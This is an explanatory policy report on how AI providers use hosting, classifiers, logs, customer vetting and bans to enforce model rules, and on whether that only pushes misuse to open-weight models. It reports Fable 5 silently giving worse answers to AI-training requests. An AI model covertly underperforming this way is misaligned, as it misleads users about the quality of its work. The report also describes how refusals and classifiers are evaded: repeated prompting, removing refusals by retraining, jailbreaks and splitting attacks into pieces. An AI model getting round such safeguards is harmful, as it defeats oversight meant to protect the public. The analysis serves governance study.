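# Whether AI providers can enforce refusals and bans by controlling the hardware that runs a model

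## Who holds the model, the machines and the power to stop use

Companies that offer AI models over the internet set rules for their use and enforce them largely by controlling the computers that run the models. This control lets a company refuse a request, ban a customer or withdraw a model. It weakens when a customer runs a model on rented machines, and ends when someone downloads a model and runs it at home. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much this control achieves.

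A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which store what the model has learned. To run the model, which is called inference, a computer loads the weights onto suitable chips, takes in a user's text and calculates an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can do this, even without permission from the developer, the company that trained the model.

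Most users never have a copy of the model. They use a hosted model, which means they send requests over a network to a provider and get answers back, while the weights and the machines stay with the provider. The provider is often the developer and sometimes a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and change them. People who run such a model on machines they own or rent, with no provider in between, are self-hosting.

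### Refusals, and the measures around a model

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. This behavior is part of the weights, so any copy of them includes it. Providers add other measures around the model. A classifier is a separate program that screens requests or answers and can block them. Logs let staff review a customer's activity, and a ban ends the customer's access.

Toby Shevlane made much the same distinction early on in *Structured Access* (2022), separating controls built into the software from controls built into the procedure for accessing it. A developer who does not want a language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or could leave the model unchanged and refuse customers who plan to use it that way. Companies now use a mix of these controls. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by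 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term defence-in-depth for layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage.

Most of the layers of protection stop working once a model's weights are public. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model. The model still has its trained refusals, but people who have the weights can often remove them easily with a little more training. Sometimes they don't need to retrain it at all. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks in AISI's tests, and the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. This result covers one model in one field, and other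 developers may train refusals that hold better, but nobody can recall a copy of a model once it is published.

### Four arrangements

Nearly all use of AI models falls under one of four arrangements. In a managed model service, a cloud company runs the model and the customer only sends requests. With rented machines, the cloud company supplies only computing capacity and the customer installs any software it likes. A model can refuse requests in all four arrangements, so the column on blocking covers only checks that someone adds outside the model.

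| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can read the requests | Who can block one request | Who can stop all use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Managed model service | The cloud operator, which runs a copy supplied by the developer | The cloud operator, as far as its contracts allow; usually not the developer | The cloud operator | The cloud operator, for its own customers; the developer only as far as its contract reaches |
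| Rented machines | The customer | The customer; the cloud operator does not normally look | The customer | The cloud operator can close the account, but the customer can take the weights elsewhere |
| User's own machines | The user | The user | The user | The user |

The first row gives a developer a great deal of power. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts. A developer could not have switched off an open-weight model for everyone in this way.

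Control is less clear-cut when a model runs on a managed service. For Bedrock, its managed service, Amazon's cloud arm AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that Amazon staff run. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer cannot enter those accounts and so sees neither the logs nor the customers' requests. Microsoft similarly assures customers who use the OpenAI models it hosts that OpenAI does not get their prompts.

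These contract terms can change. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers who wanted that model on Bedrock at its launch had to let Amazon send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic for 30-day retention and human review. That had changed by November. Under AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon keeps the material for up to 30 days and may review it, and Anthropic receives none of it. Most other models on Bedrock require no human review. The model and the cloud service were the same under both sets of terms, so owning the machines did not by itself determine who could read the requests.

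The name on the invoice also doesn't show which row of the table applies. A customer can buy Claude through Microsoft's cloud and pay Microsoft for it, but according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the service, on Microsoft's machines or its own, and reviews content that its safety systems flag. This arrangement therefore belongs in the first row. Microsoft tells customers that Anthropic alone decides who gets access to one restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview.

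A court case suggests that a developer can lose control of a model even when its weights are unpublished. Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company had told a federal appeals court it had no view into Claude and no "kill switch" for it once the Pentagon had deployed the model. Anthropic had a reason to stress its lack of control, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk for allegedly meddling in how the military uses its technology. Still, the claim fits the table, because someone else was running Claude's unpublished weights in that setting.

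### One request, four outcomes

Suppose someone asks a model to write a program that would encrypt a hospital's files so that the sender can demand a ransom.

On its own service, the developer can stop the request at several points. It may refuse the person an account at sign-up. A classifier may block the request before the model processes it, the model may refuse, or a second classifier may block the answer before it reaches the user. If all of these fail, staff who review the logs can still ban the account afterwards, which may prevent further requests.

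A managed model service has most of the same stopping points, but the cloud operator's staff control them. Microsoft filters prompts and answers, can send a sample of suspicious traffic to human reviewers, and can slow down or suspend an account. Amazon relies more on later review. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes blocking a request immediately only for apparent child sexual abuse material. For certain models, Amazon also stores traffic and checks it later, and it may suspend customers who break the terms. On that description, the customer could get an answer to the hospital request and lose the account afterwards, unless the model refuses or another filter intervenes. If a developer bans someone, that person can also try a cloud operator's copy of the same model, and neither company will connect the attempts unless they share information.

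On rented machines, the request passes from the customer's own software to the customer's own copy of an open-weight model. The only obstacle is the refusal trained into the weights, which the customer may already have trained away. The cloud operator knows who pays the bill and how heavily the chips are used, but it normally does not see the request. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rates cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible for companies that rent out computing power. It judges cutting off one particular model to be technically impossible at the time unless the operator looks at the customer's code or data, but adds that further technical work might change that. So if the police or a victim lead the operator to the account behind the hospital request, it can cut off the customer's access to the machines, but the customer keeps the model file.

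If the person runs the model on a home computer, there is no account to close. A refusal might delay them, but after that any remaining protection has to come from outside the AI industry, from the hospital's own security and the police.

### Where the question came from

In a 2022 chapter, Shevlane set out the theory behind the hosted arrangement under the name "structured access." Shevlane treats a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, so a developer can let people use the model while keeping the information, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. Approved users reached it through an interface, and OpenAI could watch for rule-breaking and cut people off.

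The alternative was to publish part of the information and withhold the rest, and Shevlane gave an example of how badly that works. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to get text out of it. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which let them do everything with it. No version of the file allowed only the good uses. Shevlane also anticipated the objection that structured access hands power to AI companies, and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access.

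From 2023, a second group of proposals focused on whoever owns the chips rather than on the developer. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to verify their customers, as banks must. That December, in a comment to the Commerce Department titled *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) noted that a company that sells a chip cannot control it after export, whereas a cloud operator that rents one out can cut off the customer at any stage.

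*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and seventeen colleagues (2024), is the main statement of the programme. Three of them explained the reasoning for a wider audience in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024). Big clusters of chips are hard to hide, governments can keep chips from particular buyers, computing power is easy to measure, and very few companies make the chips. Governments were already basing rules on the computing power used to train a model. The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act set extra requirements for those above 10²⁵.

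These proposals were aimed at the few organisations able to train or deploy the most powerful models at scale, and their supporters wanted small customers left alone. Heim and colleagues excluded services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. Monitoring for training runs that use tens of thousands of chips will not reveal one person asking a model about ransomware. The three-author 2024 article also concedes that the amount of computing power needed for any given ability keeps falling, which makes that ability harder to detect and withhold. The proposals supplied much of the vocabulary for the present argument, but they were not designed to answer whether the company running a model can stop a determined user.

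There are three main views on that question. The first is that hosting makes rules enforceable, because a provider can see what its customers do and cut them off. The second is that enforcement mostly moves misuse to open-weight models and to hosts that vet their customers less. The third is that hosts should not be gatekeepers, even if they enforce the rules well. Much of the disagreement is about four questions that evidence can help answer: how well refusals and bans hold on hosted models, what a cloud operator can see and stop on rented machines, what private users can do with open-weight models on their own hardware, and whether misuse has moved to those models.

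## The case that hosting makes rules enforceable

The argument that hosting makes rules enforceable is based on the fact that every request to a hosted model passes through a computer the provider controls.

Governments already rely on airlines to check identities, keep passenger records and refuse boarding, and on banks to carry out comparable duties against money laundering. Heim and colleagues want companies that rent out computing power to play the same role between governments and AI companies, in four capacities. As a securer, the provider protects an AI company's weights and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores high-level information about who used how much computing power, which investigators can consult after an incident. As a verifier, it checks a customer's identity and whether the machines are doing what the customer declared, such as training several small models rather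 than one very large one. As an enforcer, it slows, restricts or ends the customer's access.

They don't expect all four to work equally well. Cloud operators already keep detailed records and close accounts, so those tasks are easy. Good ordinary security should stop opportunistic thieves, but probably not persistent, well-funded experts. Verification is harder. An operator can probably recognise a very large training job from billing and hardware data, but it can't check what went into it without looking at the customer's code or files.

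The proposal leaves out ready-made model services, but Heim and colleagues say in a footnote that the same capacities could help if governments wanted to regulate those services. Verification should be easier for them because a company that runs the model itself receives requests as readable text and doesn't have to guess what a customer is doing from the load on its chips.

AISI says that monitoring, classifiers and bans require control over access to a model. It adds that once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer withdraw the model or improve its safeguards when someone finds a weakness. AISI also sees a benefit for users of open-weight models in this, because no provider can change or retire them.

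Anthropic has acted on this reasoning. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Before any wider release, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. OpenAI was also choosing which defenders could use its most capable models for security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Both companies earn money by selling access, so they would have a reason to keep their weights private even if nobody misused them.

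When Anthropic did release a model of this class to everyone in June 2026, its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, conceded that the company probably can't rule out a universal jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards for a range of harmful tasks. Anthropic aims to make such jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. On this version of the argument, a provider can tolerate some failures as long as it notices them and reacts in time.

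### From sign-up to shutdown

A provider can enforce its rules at seven points. At each one, it needs control of some part of the system, and usually a contract that lets it use that control.

Enforcement begins with checks on customers' identity and location, which work because nobody can reach the model without an account. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers may use Claude only in countries that Anthropic supports and may not give access to people or countries under US sanctions. They must also cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. AWS requires less at the start, only a valid email address and form of payment.

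A classifier can screen each request before the model answers, but the provider has to control the software that carries requests to the model, because a user who controlled it could switch the classifier off. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. If a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the system notified the user. Anthropic included distillation because a competitor could use it to copy Fable 5's abilities and release them without the safeguards. Anthropic's commercial terms also forbid customers from training competing models on Claude.

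The model may then refuse. Its refusal comes from the weights, so it doesn't depend on a contract or on control of the hardware. But controlling the hardware protects the refusal from tampering, because customers can't retrain weights they never receive.

If the model does answer, it generates the text on the provider's machine, where a second classifier can check it before the user sees it. This can catch a request that looked harmless until the model responded. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, says the company may monitor use and block or modify the model's output.

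Some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when someone splits an attack into innocent-looking pieces. To find it, the provider has to store the traffic and let software or staff look through it. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic required all traffic on its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, including on other companies' clouds, though the arrangement with Amazon has since changed. Anthropic also promised to log every time a person looked at the data.

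Cloud contracts differ most on how far the provider may read customers' data. Google Cloud automatically screens requests to its generative AI services and may log a customer's prompts if the screening finds something suspicious. Its general terms also let it review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible violation. AWS promises not to access customers' content except where necessary to maintain or provide its services or to comply with the law. Its acceptable use policy reserves a right to investigate suspected violations, but how much AWS could read would depend on what counts as necessary.

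A provider that finds a violation can warn the customer or cut them off. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies users when it confirms a violation and may take further measures if violations are repeated. Google Cloud gives business customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable use policy before it may suspend them, but it can act immediately to protect its systems or other customers, or to obey the law. AWS can suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the use might be fraudulent or poses a security risk to its services or to anyone else. It also requires customers to cut off any of their own users once they learn that those users are breaking the rules. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that a customer or one of its users has broken the usage or regional rules. All three companies can also end a contract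 without giving a reason, with 30 days' notice.

These cloud terms also cover rented machines, where the operator doesn't run the model. AWS bans illegal activity and any use that violates the security of a network or computer. Its policy was last updated in July 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the list of banned uses doesn't mention AI. Google Cloud bans phishing and distributing viruses, and its policy explicitly covers AI agents. An attack on a hospital would break both sets of rules. If Google Cloud suspends a project, it shuts down everything running in it and locks the users out. They can appeal, and after nine months Google marks the project for deletion.

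Finally, the provider can withdraw a model from everyone just by no longer running it, since users have no copies. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic may end service immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service. AWS and Google normally give 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service, but both make exceptions for legal compliance, and AWS can end an agreement at once if it loses the right to a partner's technology.

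### How a rule becomes a block

"Don't help hackers" is too vague a rule for a classifier, because security staff do many of the same things as criminals, often with the same tools. Anthropic has therefore published four categories of cybersecurity requests that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware or other malware, moving stolen data out of a network, sabotaging power or water systems | Block all of it |
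| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to test its security), writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
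| Benign | Fixing known flaws, debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow it, though some mistaken blocks will occur |

The request for a program to encrypt a hospital's files belongs in the first row. Anthropic put actions there if they help attackers far more than defenders or can cause severe harm. Defenders regularly use a few of them, such as techniques for evading antivirus software, but Anthropic prohibits these anyway because they are so common in real attacks.

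The second row is harder because a professional tester and a criminal can send exactly the same request. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A criminal can claim to have permission, so a classifier can't reliably tell the two apart from the text, and the provider needs to know something about the account.

Classifiers also make mistakes near the boundary, so Anthropic blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A wider margin stops more harmful requests but frustrates more programmers. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 wider than in any earlier launch, and it can change the margin without retraining the model.

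Anthropic's limit on finding flaws depends partly on what its competitors' models can do. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to let it find the rest so that defenders can fix them. As other models improve, Anthropic has less reason to block this kind of work.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

If the provider knows who is asking, it can apply different rules to different people. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Claude Fable and Claude Mythos as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards in one of those fields.

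For security work, applicants go through a vetting programme that Anthropic enlarged in October 2026. Anthropic explains in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models block most cyber work to limit what attackers can do, but that defenders need the same abilities to protect their systems. It lists the conditions for the programme's three tiers in *Cyber Verification Program*.

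The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as responding to attacks and analysing malware. Individuals can apply with a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access allows at most 75 users to attack systems with permission and to write exploits. It is open only to organisations. An in-house team has to document its employer's security programme, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and supply evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Specialized Access allows at most 25 users to test systems such as power grids and interbank payments, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

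Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent, so even an approved tester shouldn't get help with ransoming a hospital. Approval for cyber work doesn't lift the biology safeguards. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

The programme depends on someone being able to review what approved users do. By default, Anthropic requires data retention and human review of the requests that its automated systems flag. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support that review, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations it has exempted from data retention. Even with a hosted model, a developer may have to limit who can join such a programme when another company runs the machines.

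A developer couldn't run such a scheme with published weights. It could release a cautious version to the public and send a less cautious one to vetted testers, but any tester could share the second file. Even the cautious release would fail with Fable and Mythos, because much of the difference between them lies in classifiers that run alongside the model. Anyone with Fable's weights could run them without the classifiers and get something close to Mythos.

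### Repairing a rule after it fails

Soon after Fable 5's launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to get past its safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. When the model came back online, the new classifier applied to everyone, and nobody could keep using the old version.

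This repair may not have deprived attackers of much. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Still, the company closed a known hole in less than three weeks, and it could do the same for a worse one.

DeepSeek can publish a better version of its open-weight V4-Pro, but it can't stop people who prefer the old one from keeping it and passing it on.

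To decide which jailbreaks to fix first, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw then would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Anthropic says it will start temporary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

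A host can also correct a rule that is too strict. Fable 5 originally handed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. Anthropic says harmful and useful requests in biology are often hard to tell apart, since research on a treatment sometimes requires making the dangerous compound that causes the disease. In August 2026 the company cut biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In the next reported adjustment, which was broader, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. It can reverse either change if it proves to be a mistake.

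### Being able to enforce a rule and choosing to

Almost every clause that lets a provider investigate, block or suspend uses the word "may". Customers agree that AWS may investigate a suspected violation, but AWS doesn't promise the public that it will. Companies also have commercial reasons to hold back. For models outside its "Frontier" category, Google Cloud by default doesn't log prompts for abuse monitoring if the customer has a master agreement, although it could do so with the same machines and software.

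Customers can push a provider to change course quickly. At launch, Fable 5 silently gave worse answers to people who wanted help training advanced language models. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers, and Anthropic soon switched to openly passing such requests to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The objections were reasonable, and the new rule was arguably better. Anthropic changed its mind about how to use its control over its machines, but it had as much control after the complaints as before.

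Supporters of this view differ over how much to leave to the companies. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud operators should have legal obligations and could also set stricter terms of their own. Anthropic, which wrote its own rules for Fable 5, has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

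## The case that enforcement only moves misuse elsewhere

A provider can have full control of its own machines and still prevent little harm, if the people it turns away do the same thing with another model. Critics of tight restrictions think this is mostly what happens. Their argument has two premises:

1. People determined to misuse AI avoid services that watch them and can cut them off.
2. Open-weight models are good enough for what these people want to do.

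If both are true, blocks and bans on hosted models stop few determined misusers and mainly affect honest users, who keep using those models. The argument needs both premises, because a criminal who hates being watched still has to use a hosted model if nothing else can do the job, and a good open-weight model changes little if most criminals can't or won't set it up.

The burden on honest users is the easiest part to measure. Anthropic tested its safeguards for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the safeguards blocked every task for unvetted users and 46 for the lowest tier of the vetting programme. They blocked none in the middle tier, where the model completed 34, as many as without safeguards. A freelance tester can't join that tier and would still run into most of the blocks, even with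 a client's permission.

### Saxe's version

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and cybersecurity, made this argument in two posts in the summer of 2026. The first, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, appeared about a week after the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Until then, Saxe wrote, attackers who used the best models could open fake accounts and trick a model into helping, but the provider kept logs that might later expose their methods and targets. Saxe argued that GLM-5.2 removed that risk. Saxe expected some attackers to train away its refusals easily and run it privately on eight high-end chips "in a warehouse somewhere", and others to buy access on a black market, as they already buy malware and stolen passwords.

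In the second post, *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, published on 1 July, Saxe (2026) turned this argument into a policy. Saxe wrote that attackers are "unlikely to rely heavily on closed models" because dedicated teams monitor and block them there. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, and attackers can make them more useful than closed ones by removing the safety training and adding training of their own. Saxe therefore wants companies to offer their best cyber abilities widely on hosted models, while monitoring use and responding quickly to abuse. Saxe expects defenders to gain more than attackers because defenders are more numerous, have far more chips and control the software under attack.

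Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. These models would help some attackers, but Saxe thinks it would be more dangerous for Chinese-controlled models to run commands on much of the democratic world's infrastructure. On this view, restriction is "a losing battle." A Lawfare column similarly calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to secure their systems instead.

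Saxe objects to blocking whole kinds of security work but accepts hosts monitoring their customers, and concedes that monitoring seems to have limited attackers' use of the best models until June. Saxe expects logs and quick bans to keep attackers away even without the blocks, but neither post offers a test of that.

Saxe also points out that attackers have had AI capable of social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) for a few years without transforming their operations. That is a fair reason for calm, but attackers who are slow to adopt new tools may also be slow to set up their own models, which would weaken the first premise.

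### Governance papers on weakening control

Several governance papers from 2026 also describe control weakening, though they draw different lessons from it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once the weights of a dangerous model are public, a government would have to watch small clusters of chips everywhere, and Barnett calls such a release "almost impossible" to reverse. Barnett also cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett sees this as a reason for governments to act before anyone trains such a model. The ease of copying weights can therefore be used to argue for stricter control as well as looser control.

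Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, takes a view closer to Saxe's. Gomes argues that if governments restrict access and offer no supervised alternative, demand moves from auditable services to informal and offshore ones. Subsidised access to monitored cloud machines would keep more users under oversight, although people who want to avoid it would still leave. As evidence, Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned public AI tools. These examples show people getting round rules, but they don't show criminals switching to open-weight models, and the employees were probably using mostly hosted services.

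How easily people can move elsewhere seems to depend on who they are. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing models in use and finds none adequate against a state that runs a model on its own infrastructure. It rates all seven enforcement methods as adequate against the least capable organisations deploying a model. These are one researcher's judgements, and a second person checked the readiness ratings for only seven of the twenty methods, but a ban plausibly works better on people with few technical skills.

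Lawful customers can move too. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on isolated classified networks, with "no usage policy to negotiate".

### A simple formula

An example invented for this report shows how much depends on the two premises. Suppose 100 people each attempt something harmful, and all of them would succeed with a hosted model if nobody blocked them. The host blocks 90. Of those, 72 switch to an open-weight model that succeeds half as often, so 36 of them still succeed. Adding the 10 people the host missed brings the total to 46 successes instead of 100, so enforcement has prevented 54% of the harm.

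In general, if the host blocks a share *b* of attempts, a share *s* of the blocked attempts move to an open-weight model, and that model succeeds *r* times as often as the hosted one, then:

share of harm prevented = *b* × (1 − *s* × *r*)

| Share blocked (*b*) | Share that move (*s*) | Relative success (*r*) | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 25% |
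| 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 74% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

None of these values is an estimate. The second and third rows show why better classifiers may prevent little additional harm. The host in the third row misses a tenth as many attempts as the host in the second, but it prevents only three percentage points more harm because most of the remaining harm happens on machines it doesn't control. The fourth row shows that enforcement can still work well when a strong open-weight model is available, if few people switch to it. The claim that enforcement only moves misuse is literally true only in the last row.

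If Saxe is right that attackers can make an open-weight model better than a hosted one, *r* could exceed 1. With *s* at 0.8, blocking would increase harm if *r* were above 1.25. That seems unlikely to happen often, since attackers who knew of a better tool would probably switch without being blocked.

The formula treats all attempts as equally harmful, but the people skilled enough to run their own model may also do the most damage. In that case, *s* could be low when measured by the number of people but high when measured by harm.

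It also leaves out cost, which could discourage or encourage switching to an open model. Eight high-end chips are expensive, but Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of comparable closed models.

The formula also leaves out deterrence. Some people never try a hosted model because they fear being logged, so they don't appear among the 100 attempts. A few of them give up on the crime, and others start with an open-weight model. Finally, the formula counts an attack next year the same as an attack today, although a year may be long enough to fix the flaw the attacker needs.

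### Whether defenders use the delay

The main reply to the displacement argument rests on this last omission. A provider may not be able to keep an ability from attackers forever, but if it can do so for a few months while defenders fix their software, later attackers will find less to exploit, whichever model they use.

A host can arrange such a head start because it decides who gets access first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, whose roughly 50 early users included Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation. In the launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and warned that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls the project a "differential access program". By August, Anthropic was crediting the project with giving defenders "a window of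 time" (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. In October the company reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities for April to July, according to The Hacker News.

The window closed, or nearly closed, at the end of August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of finding known flaws, scoring 84.5%. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Finding known flaws is only one part of an attack, so GLM-5.3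 may not match Mythos Preview in other respects. If it is close enough, defenders had less than five months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to reach this level within 6 to 12 months.

The best public record of how much they fixed in that time covers open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic lists some of the findings in a public ledger. The May figures in the table come from Anthropic's update and a message on the security site Openwall (2026). The later figures come from two analyses of the ledger, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

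| Date of count | Possible flaws found | Entries in the ledger | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,611 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 2,736 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 7,349 | 217 |

In the September count, the nearest to GLM-5.3's release, projects had fixed 0.8% of the possible flaws and about 7% of those in the ledger. Both figures are low, though the first is too harsh a measure of the projects because nobody had yet checked most of the findings or told the maintainers about them.

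In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of known fixes: many flaws were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before publication, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. By September, the 90 days had passed for all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if every fix in the September count was for one of those flaws, the count would cover only 13% of them.

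Unannounced fixes probably do make the record look worse than it is. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. The ledger also listed more than 1,600 duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck had warned that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. If that explains the duplicates, more flaws have been fixed than the ledger shows, but other people can evidently find the same flaws without Mythos.

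The reports overloaded some maintainers, who asked Anthropic to slow down, and not all the reports were worth their time. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reviewed 34 of them. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and the six confirmed ones were of low severity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the project's figures and objected that Anthropic was withholding details. Anthropic says that details of unfixed flaws would help attackers.

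Companies that could repair their own code did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. The ledger doesn't cover partners' own software, so it can't show whether Mozilla was typical, and the overall share of flaws fixed before GLM-5.3 is still unknown.

One of Anthropic's own figures supports Saxe's view. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, nearly ten times as many as the ledger showed fixed after seven months. The comparison is unfair to Glasswing because these customers were repairing their own code, but it suggests that wide access to a good hosted model can help defenders more than narrow access to a better one.

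So far the unfixed flaws don't seem to have caused much harm. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws. But that count excludes any attacks through unpublished flaws, and GLM-5.3's weights had been public for little more than two months.

### Measuring *s* and *r*

Providers usually don't know where the people they ban go. To estimate *s*, investigators would need to record which model an attacker used, whether it was self-hosted, and whether a provider had blocked the attacker before. If malicious requests to hosted services fell after the release of a strong open-weight model while attacks continued at the same rate, that would also suggest a high *s*. Providers' threat reports, which Saxe cites as a sign that there is no crisis, are weak evidence about *s* because attackers who have left a service no longer appear in its logs.

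To estimate *r*, researchers could give people of similar skill the same attack to carry out on a test network. Half would use a hosted model with its safeguards off, and half an open-weight model with its refusals removed. The researchers would count completed attacks and include the time people spent getting the model to run.

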